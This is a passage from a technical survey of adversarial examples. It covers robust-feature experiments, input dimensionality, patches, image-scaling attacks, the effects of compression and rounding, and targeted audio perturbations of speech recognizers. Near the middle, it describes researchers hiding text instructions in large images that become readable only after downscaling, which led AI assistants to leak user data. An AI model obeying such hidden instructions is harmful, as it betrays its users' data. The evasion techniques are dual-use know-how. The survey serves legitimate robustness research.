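Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the stronger evidence, because under the fixed rule a network could have learned to label cat-shaped things "deer" and then failed on nearly every ordinary cat. Instead, it labelled 43.7% of the test images correctly, so it must have learned a good deal from the perturbations that also holds for unaltered images.

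Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment in the other direction, rebuilding each training image to keep mainly the features used by a network trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training). Starting from an unrelated image, they adjusted the pixels until that network's last internal layer responded as it did to the original. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images had good accuracy and was fairly robust. When they used an ordinary network to rebuild the images, the new network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. The two new networks were trained the same way, so the difference in robustness came from the data.

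This also explains transfer attacks, since separately trained networks tend to find the same fragile patterns. The researchers trained five types of network on the fixed-rule set. The types that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original classifier.

### Objections to the fragile-feature account

Commenting on the paper in the journal Distill, Goh (*Robust Feature Leakage*, 2019) pointed out that a targeted attack may also add a faint trace of robust features, such as the target's visible shape or colour. When the new labels are random, nothing else in the image predicts them, so even a faint trace helps. He attributed at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy to this leakage. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (*Discussion and Author Responses*, 2019) replied that they had designed the fixed-rule set to account for this. In that set, the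 robust features point strongly to the wrong class, so a trace of the right one can't outweigh them.

Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the second network was merely copying the first, a process called distillation. He showed that networks can learn from other data that a model has mislabelled. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the effect carries over to different types of network, so the second network can't be copying weights. It could be copying features, which is their own hypothesis, but the copy would work on real images only if those features did.

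*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes how to build adversarial examples that contain no useful features. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks on CIFAR-10 and changed the attack so that it pushed the target network towards the wrong label while the other ten still predicted the right one. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, moving every label to the next class in the list. The last two columns of the table show how often the newly trained network gave ordinary test images their correct label, and how often it gave them the next label in the list, as it would if it had learned from the visible content.

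| Attack | Success on the target | Transfer to a new network | Correct label | Next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His examples fooled the target network almost every time but rarely fooled other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing about the real classes. He concluded that ordinary PGD finds features but that bugs are also abundant. The PGD results also qualify the original finding, because under the L∞ attack the new network followed the visible content more often than the perturbations.

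Nakkiran's second demonstration used data with no fragile features. The task was to tell black images from white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can solve it and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. When a deep network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to alter its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The cause here was overfitting, much as Tanay and Griffin had proposed.

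Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They said they had claimed only that enough adversarial examples come from features that fixing the bugs won't solve the problem, not that all of them do. They also observed that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer to other models and aren't useful for training them, which fits their account of transfer. I think the exchange narrows the claim in the original title considerably but doesn't invalidate the experiment. Later work has kept the distinction between features and bugs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that don't directly use fragile features "adversarial bugs".

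It is less clear what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates accidental artefacts of a dataset from small patterns that look meaningless alone but are linked to visible, meaningful ones, and argues that the linked patterns make perturbations less strange than they appear. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are useful more generally. If they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

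### How much of image space a network assigns to each class

Fragile features explain why some small change will alter the label, but they are less helpful in explaining why an attacker can usually get a picture of a dog classified as anything they choose. Geometric explanations start from distances between inputs in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed that, for a simple artificial dataset, even a small error rate means a typical input lies close to a misclassified one. Ilyas and colleagues objected that such results can't fully explain adversarial examples in real images, because researchers have trained reasonably robust networks on standard datasets with the same number of pixels.

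Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, therefore looked at a quantity that differs between networks. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to c with more than 90% confidence:

{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }.

D is the number of pixel values, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The set includes any image that satisfies the condition, whether or not a person would see a cat in it.

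The sampling procedure starts from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the network's probability for "cat", clipping pixel values to the valid range. It stops as soon as the probability passes 0.9, then starts the next sample from new noise.

They measure the dimension of the resulting collection in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

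(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 50. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2, rather than 3, because one direction dominates. The other measure compares the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become more alike as the dimension rises. It gives only a lower bound here, because an accurate estimate would need an astronomical number of samples.

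For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. For photographs of a single class, the two methods gave about 10 and 20. An ImageNet network used over 130,000 of its 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. The pattern also held for CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. Its figure was about as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

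The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread. It differs from the strict mathematical dimension of the perceptual manifold, which is 3,072 for any ordinary network because a small enough change in any direction keeps a confident classification confident. The search starts from random noise, which is already evenly spread, and a fragile network classifies it as a cat after a very slight change, so the samples keep almost all of that spread. The comparison with photographs is also not exact, since people recognize cats in drawings and in noisy or oddly coloured pictures that the dataset lacks.

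Salvatore and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why a high dimension should make a network fragile. They replace the perceptual manifold with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the space of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max( 0, √(d/6) − R )²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no width adds 1/6 to the squared distance, so the distance shrinks as d grows. In their simulation it fell from about 500 to about 50.

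That supports the direction of the effect but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 brightness steps moves the image by only 1.7. Real networks are far more fragile than the ellipsoid model implies, and their perceptual manifolds may not resemble ellipsoids.

The evidence from real networks is correlational. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, although nobody had trained them for that. As the dimension fell, the squared distance from random noise to the manifold rose from near zero to about 600. The link between distance and dimension is probably due partly to the method, because the same search produces both figures. The link with robust accuracy is more informative because AutoAttack measures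 robust accuracy separately, starting from real images. Even so, adversarial training could cause both the robustness and the lower dimension, and the researchers did not test whether lowering the dimension alone increases robustness.

Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, about 25 times the figure for photographs, and a dimension of about 150 by the neighbour method. Most of their samples still looked like noise, and the exceptions came from the classes with the lowest dimensions. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples for "horse", "dog" and "deer" were recognizable, and the participation ratios for those classes were 140, 133 and 80. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced no recognizable samples, and its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016.

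### Do people share the weakness?

The perturbations that change a network's answer usually leave the picture looking the same to a person. Human vision may still have similar weak points, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer with respect to the pixels to rule them out. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) cite Kriegeskorte's 2015 suggestion that each person may have individual vulnerabilities that are hard to find. They also cite experiments, including one by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in which images optimized against adversarially trained networks influenced human behaviour. People and robust networks therefore share some sensitivities.

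Reznik and colleagues asked whether robust networks also place the boundaries between categories where people do. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and used an image generator to search for pictures to which two of the networks gave different labels with high confidence, such as "lion" and "garbage truck". Sixty participants then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures, with ten people judging each picture.

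Each network's predictions matched individual answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures that targeted it, while the majority vote of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The design explains part of the gap. The two networks always disagree and the participant must choose one network's answer, so the average over the four networks has to be about 50% whatever people answer. One network could still have scored well above 50%. A simulation showed that a network with human-like preferences would have reached about 86%, but none of the four exceeded 51.3%.

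A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that had no role in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with participants.

This seems to conflict with the recognizable horses and dogs that Salvatore and colleagues found in their most robust networks. One reason may be that Salvatore and colleagues included some networks with no robustness at all, whereas Reznik and colleagues tested only highly ranked ones. The pictures also differ. Adversarial training on ImageNet typically teaches a network to ignore changes of up to 4 brightness steps around real photographs. It doesn't directly teach the network where to draw the boundary between "lion" and "garbage truck" in a picture very different from any photograph.

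## Does a larger input make evasion easier?

Image networks trained in the ordinary way usually become easier to fool as their inputs get larger, but "larger" can mean several things. An input can contain more values in total. A photograph can show the same scene at a higher resolution, which adds values that mostly repeat their neighbours. An attacker can alter a bigger part of the image, for example with a bigger sticker. A table row, such as a loan application, can have more fields.

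### The square-root argument

Take a linear classifier with d weights, all equal in size, and suppose the list of weights has an L2 length of 1. Each weight is then either +1/√d or −1/√d. With an L∞ budget of ε, FGSM changes every input value by ε and shifts the score by

ε × d × (1/√d) = ε√d.

At ε = 8/255, the shift is 1.74 for a 32 × 32 colour image (3,072 values) and 12.2 for a 224 × 224 colour image (150,528 values).

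The result depends on how fast the weights shrink as d grows. If they shrank like 1/d, the attacker's shift would be the same at every size. In standard practice they shrink like 1/√d, because engineers draw a network's initial weights at random with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs. This keeps signals at roughly the same strength from layer to layer. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that vulnerability then grows with √d in a wide class of untrained networks, almost regardless of architecture.

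Training changes the weights, so the researchers also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a separate network of similar structure for each size. Accuracy on unaltered images didn't depend on size. But the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss, which determines how far a small L∞ attack can raise the loss, still grew with √d, and the networks became more vulnerable.

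Adversarial training weakened this effect, and strong enough training removed it. Accuracy hardly fell until about the point where the effect was nearly gone.

### Copied pixels and the choice of norm

Enlarging an image by copying its pixels adds no information, so it need not make a good classifier weaker. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* for MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. If an L2 budget of ε is enough to fool every possible classifier of the small digits on some share of images, then a budget of bε is enough to do the same for the enlarged digits, and the converse also holds. The enlarged image's L2 norm is also b times as large, so the budget is unchanged relative to the image.

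A defender can average each block back to a single pixel and run the small classifier on the result. If the attacker changed no pixel by more than ε, each average has also changed by at most ε, so the extra pixels don't help her under an L∞ limit.

This is compatible with the square-root argument. Suppose a linear classifier gives all b² copies of a pixel the same weight, and the weight vector still has length 1. An attack then shifts the score b times as far as before. Because all copies of a pixel contribute with the same sign, the unaltered image's score is also b times larger (if the constant term is scaled to match), so the attacker is no closer to changing the predicted class.

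Random initial weights break this balance by giving the copies different weights. These weights partly cancel on a real image but not under attack, because the attacker can choose which way to change each copy based on the sign of its weight. Ordinary training doesn't fix this in a linear classifier, because each step changes the weights of identical copies by the same amount, leaving their initial differences intact. Training on adversarial examples can reduce those differences, because the copies in these examples have different values.

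Experiments by Shafahi and colleagues fit this account. With ordinary training, their classifiers were far easier to fool on enlarged digits. With adversarial training, the size of the L2 change needed to fool them doubled from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 digits and doubled again at 112 × 112, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier. The researchers concluded that the added vulnerability came from the training process, not the number of pixels.

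They also compared 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of values (3,136 and 3,072) and the same number of classes. The photographs were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attributed this to the greater complexity of photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are less strongly correlated than in digits.

The comparison also depends on the choice of norm. The two perturbations have L2 lengths of 1.74 and 12.2, the same as the figures above. If both attackers had an L2 budget of 1.74, each could shift the score by exactly 1.74, and the larger image would give the attacker no advantage. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) explains why neither comparison is neutral. A fixed L2 budget allows less change per value as the image grows. Raising the budget with √d keeps the average change constant, but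 lets the attacker concentrate a larger total change on a few pixels. People who claim that large images are more vulnerable usually assume a constant change per pixel, which is probably closer to what a person would notice.

### Photographs at different resolutions

A higher-resolution photograph adds real detail as well as redundancy, so results for copied pixels may not apply to it. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same large images to four sizes and trained separate networks for each size. They used three image collections, four network types and four training or defence methods, for 192 networks in total. For each network, they measured the smallest mean squared change that fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

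The table gives the square root of that figure for the most robust network at each size, in brightness steps out of 255.

| Images | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| AI-generated pictures, sorted by generator | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The required change fell with each increase in input size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report an overall drop of roughly 6-fold to more than 20-fold, but they measure the squared change. In brightness steps, the drop is 2.4-fold to 4.7-fold. The square-root argument predicts a 6.25-fold drop, the ratio of 400 to 64, if nothing else changes. Individual networks varied more widely. For an undefended ResNet-50, a common image network, the drop was 2.8-fold on food and 11-fold on the AI-generated pictures.

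At 400 × 400, the typical change needed to produce a particular wrong label was 1.5 to 2 times larger than the change needed to produce any wrong label. This difference was smaller at high resolution than at low resolution for seeds and food, but not for the AI-generated pictures.

The number of values entering the network can't be the whole explanation. One of the four network types was built on CLIP, which resizes every image to 224 × 224, yet it too became easier to fool at higher resolutions. The reason may be that an attacker who starts from a 64 × 64 image can change fewer values than the network receives. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) studies this distinction by keeping images at 224 × 224 and limiting the perturbation to a restricted set of directions.

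Adversarial training didn't remove the resolution effect here, although strong adversarial training did in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The difference may be because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues stopped each training attack as soon as the label changed, so their networks learned from perturbations barely large enough to change it.

Theory doesn't settle the matter for photographs. Besides the result on copied pixels, Shafahi and colleagues proved a bound for any classifier and any class to which it assigns at most half of image space. In the corrected form that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give, a random image from the class is either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of an adversarial example with probability at least

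1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

U measures how concentrated the class is, and equals 1 if its images are spread evenly over the whole space. In that case, more than 99% of images would be misclassified or have an adversarial example within a distance of 1. If a change of that size is divided equally among all the values in a 224 × 224 colour image, each value changes by less than one brightness step.

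Real classes are far more concentrated. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of a box enclosing each class and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises. This makes U so large that the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. Robust classifiers of large photographs may therefore be possible, even though the networks the team tested got weaker. The team did not determine whether geometry, the data or network design caused the weakening.

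Extra detail can also help the defender. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* took networks adversarially trained on 224 × 224 photographs and tested them at other sizes without retraining. The table shows the robust accuracy of one of these networks.

| L∞ budget | 192 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

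Ordinary accuracy rose from 75.9% at 224 pixels to 77.7% at 288. With the smaller budget, the gain in accuracy at every size above 224 outweighed the attacker's advantage from having more values to change. With the larger budget, it did so only at 256. Shrinking images isn't a reliable defence. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that adversarial training gave a much better balance of accuracy and robustness on genuine 256 × 256 photographs than on shrunken copies.

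### How much of the image a patch covers

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern confined to one region of an image, where the attacker can change pixels by any amount. Suppose she places one on the 224 × 224 image from the square-root argument and changes the values inside it by half the brightness range on average. A patch covering 6.3% of the image would shift the linear classifier's score by 12.2, as much as changing every value in the image by 8 steps. A patch half that size would shift the score half as much.

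Experiments on real networks also show that attacks succeed more often as the altered area grows, though not in strict proportion. In *Minority Reports Defense* (2020), targeted patches on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pictures of clothing, succeeded on 27% of images at 4 × 4 pixels (2.0% of the image), 50% at 5 × 5 (3.2%) and 60% at 6 × 6 (4.6%). The setup favored the attacker, who made a new patch for each image and tried every position.

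For a ResNet trained on ImageNet, *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) reports that the attack success rate rises steadily with patch size, starting from 8 × 8 pixels, and is nearly 100% at 64 × 64 and above. A 64 × 64 patch would cover about 8% of the image at the usual 224 × 224 input size. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) tested patches on object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. A patch covering 5.78% of the image succeeded more than 90% of the time, while patches covering less than about 2% never succeeded more than 50% of the time. The researchers compared sizes on only eight images, but they checked each patch against a plain white one of the same size, so the result isn't just due to the patch covering the object.

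The area an attacker needs to alter also depends on the attack's goal. Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack altered 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image, but it had to be computed separately for each image and could produce any wrong label. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes a universal patch, which has to be much larger because it is meant to produce one chosen label on any image, at any position, on a network the attacker hasn't seen.

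A large area alone doesn't make a patch effective. In *Area is all you need* (2023), a patch optimized at a large size succeeded 43% of the time at that size and 22% when shrunk to a small size. A patch optimized at the small size succeeded no more than 2% of the time, even when enlarged. The paper suggests that very small patches may give the optimization too little gradient to follow.

### Tables with tens of fields

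A loan application might have 20 fields. If a linear model gives them equal weights, the weight vector has length 1, and the attacker may change each field by 8/255 of its range (about 3%), the attacker can shift the score by 0.0314 × √20, or 0.14. The same limit on each change allowed a shift of 1.74 for the small image, because the image has many more values and the small changes to them add up.

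Models for tabular data seldom weight all fields equally, however. Suppose 19 of the 20 fields have a weight of 0.1 and the last has a weight of 0.9, so the weight vector still has length 1. Changing every field by 3% of its range now shifts the score by less than 0.1, but moving the last field across its whole range shifts it by 0.9. The attacker does better by making one large change to an influential field, provided she can falsify it without anyone checking and without breaking the rules that link it to other fields.

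Many classifiers for tabular data are built from decision trees, which compare individual fields with thresholds. If an applicant's income is just below a threshold, a very small change to it can change the prediction. The number of fields is therefore a poor guide to how easy such a model is to evade.

### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

Large images allow another kind of attack, because most systems shrink them before passing them to the model. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker prepares a large picture that turns into a different one when software reduces it to the model's input size.

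Suppose a system reduces an 896 × 896 image to 224 × 224. Each output pixel corresponds to a 4 × 4 block of the original. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other 15. An attacker who knows which pixels it copies can store a second picture in them and leave the other 94% of the image unchanged. A person looking at the full-size version sees the original with some speckle, while the model receives only the second picture.

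Other methods compute each output pixel as a weighted average of input pixels, with weights a₁, a₂, … that sum to 1. To change the output pixel by Δ with the smallest L2 perturbation, the attacker changes input pixel j by

Δ · aⱼ / (a₁² + a₂² + …).

The attacker needs to change only one pixel if that pixel has all the weight, but if all 16 have equal weight, the attacker must change each by the full Δ, which makes the hidden picture visible at full size. The attack therefore works best when the software relies on a few pixels per block and the image is much larger than the model's input.

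The attacker needs to know nothing about the model except its input size. The hidden picture can be an ordinary photograph of another class. The model classifies that photograph correctly, but the system as a whole gives the wrong answer about the submitted picture.

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) applied the method to AI assistants. The security company hid written instructions in large images, and the text became readable only after the images were shrunk. The assistants followed the instructions, and the company extracted user data from systems including Google's Gemini command-line tool. This is a prompting attack rather than evasion of a classifier. The company also lists Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and Genspark as affected. SecurityWeek notes that users of command-line tools in particular may never see the shrunken image.

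Trail of Bits' work builds on a 2020 paper from TU Braunschweig, according to Open Source For You's *Trail Of Bits Launches Anamorpher, Open Source Tool Exposing Data-Theft Prompts*. The abstract of a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, describes test patterns for identifying vulnerable systems, so an attacker doesn't need to be told which scaling method a product uses.

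## How does the input's format limit what an attacker can change?

Software that alters a file before the model receives it usually makes an attack harder, although image-scaling attacks exploit it. FGSM and PGD produce a list of numbers, but the attacker has to submit a photograph, a recording, a message or a program, and there may be none that would give the model those numbers.

### Feature space and problem space

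*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of real objects the problem space and the set of input vectors the feature space. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its input vector, x = φ(z).

Suppose a spam filter receives only two numbers for each message, the count of words and the count of different words. An attack in feature space might find that the filter accepts the vector (10, 12). No message has those features, because ten words can't include twelve different ones. The vector (3, 3) is possible, but it fits "dog bites man", "man bites dog" and many other messages, so the attacker can't work out from it which message to write. Finding an object that matches a given vector is called the inverse feature-mapping problem.

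An attacker has little trouble turning a change in the input vector into a change in a digital image, since the pixel values are the input vector. When φ, the function that maps an object to its input vector, is more complicated but still smooth, the attacker can carry the gradient back through it to the object. For software, φ is usually neither smooth nor reversible, so the attacker can use the gradient to find which features to change but not which edit to make.

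Whatever the format, Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs an attack to state four things:

- **Available transformations:** the edits the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing it.
- **Preserved semantics:** what must stay the same. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice this means passing a chosen set of tests.
- **Plausibility:** whether the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
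- **Robustness to preprocessing:** whether the attack survives steps such as image compression, noise filtering or the removal of unused code.

The formal version of the last condition requires preprocessing to leave the altered object unchanged. This suits programs, where a clean-up tool either deletes the added code or leaves it alone. But JPEG compression changes almost every image slightly, so a better test for images is whether the classifier is still wrong after preprocessing.

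An attacker can express some of these limits as rules about features. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) writes them as inequalities that the altered input x + δ must satisfy. This works for relations between the fields of a table, but not for a condition like "the program still runs".

### Side effects

Changing one feature of a real object often changes others. To add a function call to a program, the attacker must also supply valid parameters and import the code that the call depends on. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features. If x is the original feature vector, δ is the intended change and η is the side-effect features, the classifier receives x + δ + η instead of x + δ.

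In an invented example, a linear malware detector flags any app that scores above zero, and a malicious app scores +0.7. The attacker finds that a calendar function has a weight of −0.9, so adding it would lower the score to −0.2. But the function needs a permission that the app didn't request before, and that permission has a weight of +0.4. The altered app scores +0.2, so the detector still flags it.

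Pierazzi and colleagues copied pieces of code from harmless Android apps into malware. Some pieces contained the harmless feature they wanted but had side effects that made an app look more malicious overall. To estimate these effects, they first inserted each piece into a nearly empty app, and discarded the piece if it made that app look more malicious overall. The estimate may be inaccurate because the same piece can have different side effects in different programs.

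Two theorems follow almost directly from the definitions. If no permitted change to the features fools the classifier, no altered real object will either. If some permitted change does fool it, a real adversarial example exists, provided the attacker can produce every permitted change exactly in a real object. Images come close to meeting this condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently. For programs, a change to the features that fools the classifier shows only that a real attack may be possible.

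Including attacks that are impossible with real inputs can distort research findings. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) examined attacks on models for data made up of linked items. Across all the attacks, a measure based on the models' accuracy on unaltered data seemed to predict attack success, with a correlation of −0.53. But some of those attacks changed the models' internal representations directly, in ways no real input could. Among the 21 results from attacks that real inputs could carry out, the correlation was +0.01. With so few results, the confidence interval runs from −0.50 to +0.48, so a moderate relationship could still exist, but the original pattern depended on the impossible attacks.

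### Rounding pixels to whole numbers

Attacks usually treat colour values as continuous, but most image files store only whole numbers. If an attack raises a value from 120 to 120.4, saving the file rounds it back to 120, while 120.6 becomes 121. A perturbation that changes every value by less than 0.5 therefore disappears when the image is saved.

The 3,072-value linear classifier with weights of ±0.01 shows what this costs the attacker. Suppose an image scores +0.05. Moving every value by 0.45 of a step in the right direction shifts the score by

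3,072 × 0.01 × 0.45/255 ≈ 0.054,

which is just enough to flip the class. After rounding, the score is +0.05 again. But the attacker can instead move 1,300 of the values by one full step and leave the rest alone. That shifts the score by 0.051, and rounding has no effect on it. The largest single change rises from 0.45 to 1 step and the L2 length from 25 to 36 steps, which is still invisible.

So rounding is more likely to defeat attacks that ignore it than attacks that account for it. Carlini and Wagner repaired their attack images after rounding by adjusting one pixel at a time, and this never failed. They also noted that rounding rarely affects FGSM at a budget of 0.1, or about 25 intensity levels per pixel. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) makes rounding part of the search. In its simplest version, the method can round each of an image's n values up or down, and it searches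 the 2ⁿ possible images for a good one.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, round each value in the direction of the gradient instead of to the nearest whole number. They point out that rounding matters most for transfer attacks, because the attacker generally saves the image to a file before using it on the target. Formats such as TIFF and OpenEXR can store fractional values, but they are much less common in machine learning than JPEG, PNG and BMP.

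### JPEG compression

JPEG also rounds values. It divides the image into 8 × 8 blocks of pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern, rather than the value of each pixel, to a multiple of some step size. The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, which people see less well, and a lower quality setting makes them all larger.

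Suppose one pattern has a strength of 37 and a step size of 10, so JPEG stores it as 40. If an attack adds 3, the strength becomes 40 and JPEG stores the same value as before. If it adds 9, the strength becomes 46 and JPEG stores 50, which raises the stored value by 10.

In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) used FGSM to alter images for an ImageNet network that classified 58% of unaltered images correctly. They then compressed the altered images at JPG quality 75.

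| L∞ budget | Accuracy before compression | Accuracy after compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

JPEG compression removed most of the damage from the smallest perturbation but little from the largest, which was still barely visible. To test whether any disturbance of the same size would help, the researchers shuffled the changes JPEG had made across the image. Accuracy with the smallest perturbation then fell to 7%, so the benefit came from the particular changes JPEG makes.

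Results like these suggested that compression could be an easy defence. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) shows a stop sign that a network classified as "max speed 100" until JPEG compression restored the right answer. However, the attack in these tests did not account for the compression.

An attacker who knows about the JPEG compression can't simply calculate a gradient through it. JPEG rounds values, and rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for changing the input. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a method for protecting photographs against use in deepfakes, solves this with a straight-through estimator, which rounds as usual when computing the network's output but treats rounding as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. The search can then move the perturbation into the coarser patterns, which compression preserves.

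In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measured how much such tricks help by placing JPEG compression in front of an ImageNet network and attacking it with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| How the attacker handles JPEG | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 70.3% |
| Ignores it | 65.7% |
| Computes the gradient as if compression changed nothing | 18.7% |
| Uses a smooth approximation of JPEG | 8.7% |
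| Uses a network trained to imitate JPEG | 5.2% |

We can't conclude from the last two rows that imitation is better, because the imitation attack ran for 100 steps and the others for 10. With 400 steps, the smooth approximation reduced accuracy to 0.26% on a sample of 5,000 images, so JPEG gave almost no protection against an attacker who planned for it.

Räber and colleagues found that some newer compression methods, which use neural networks and fill in realistic detail that compression has discarded, such as the texture of leaves, are harder to attack successfully. One of them kept accuracy at 19% after a 400-step attack with the same budget, compared with 8% when the researchers turned its realism setting down. But it also reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 62%. Another learned method, Hyperprior, appeared to lose no accuracy when the attacker used its true gradients, but only because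 those gradients were useless to her. When she used an imitation network instead, accuracy dropped below 1%.

JPEG compression was a somewhat more effective defense in *DRIFT* (2026), which attacked robot-control models with adversarial patches. At quality 50, the attack reduced the robots' task success by only 2%. When the attacker included compression in the optimization, the reduction was 28.7%, still well below the reduction without compression. A more thorough search might have narrowed that gap.

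### Cropping and resizing

Cropping deletes any part of the perturbation outside the frame. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which blurs the precise pattern of increases and decreases in pixel values that a small attack relies on. The network in the JPEG experiment by Dziugaite and colleagues takes the central 221 × 221 pixels of an image whose shorter side is 256 pixels, so a square photograph loses about a quarter of its area. They added their perturbations after this step, so the attack didn't have to survive it.

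An attacker who can't predict the crop can prepare for many crops at once. She chooses the perturbation that raises the average loss over a set of random transformations t:

maximize E[ L( t(x + δ), y ) ], with δ within the budget.

In expectation over transformation, the attacker applies several random crops or resizings at each step, computes the gradient for each, and moves in the average direction. The perturbation usually has to be larger because it must work in many versions of the image. According to Zhu and colleagues, some transfer attacks also resize and pad images at random, to keep the perturbation from depending too closely on the surrogate model.

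### Sound

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, called samples. The speech recognizer DeepSpeech uses audio with 16,000 samples per second, each a 16-bit whole number, so five seconds of speech contain 80,000 values. Each value has 65,536 possible levels, compared with 256 for a colour value in an image, so rounding an attacker's changes to whole numbers matters much less in audio.

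Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made DeepSpeech transcribe recordings as any phrase they chose. The recognizer splits the sound into 50 frames per second, converts each frame into a description of its frequencies, and outputs a probability for every character in every frame. It then merges repeated characters and deletes blanks, so "h h – i i" becomes "hi". Many frame-by-frame sequences give the same phrase, and the phrase's probability is the sum over all of them:

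P(phrase) = Σ over sequences of ( p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N ),

where pᵢ is the probability of the sequence's character in frame i. The attacker minimizes −log P for her phrase plus a penalty on the size of the perturbation. Every stage up to these probabilities is differentiable, including the conversion to frequencies, so she can calculate the gradient for each sample.

The attack succeeded for all 1,000 combinations they tried, 100 recordings with 10 target phrases each. They measured each perturbation by its loudest sample relative to the loudest sample of the recording, in decibels:

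20 · log₁₀( max |δ| / max |x| ).

The average change was −31 dB relative to the recording, which means its peak was about 2.8% as high as the recording's. Making the recognizer output no text was easier and required a change of less than −45 dB. Making it transcribe classical music as speech was harder and required −20 dB. A single FGSM step could cause transcription errors but could not produce a chosen phrase, so treating the model as nearly linear, which works fairly well for images, works poorly for speech recognition.

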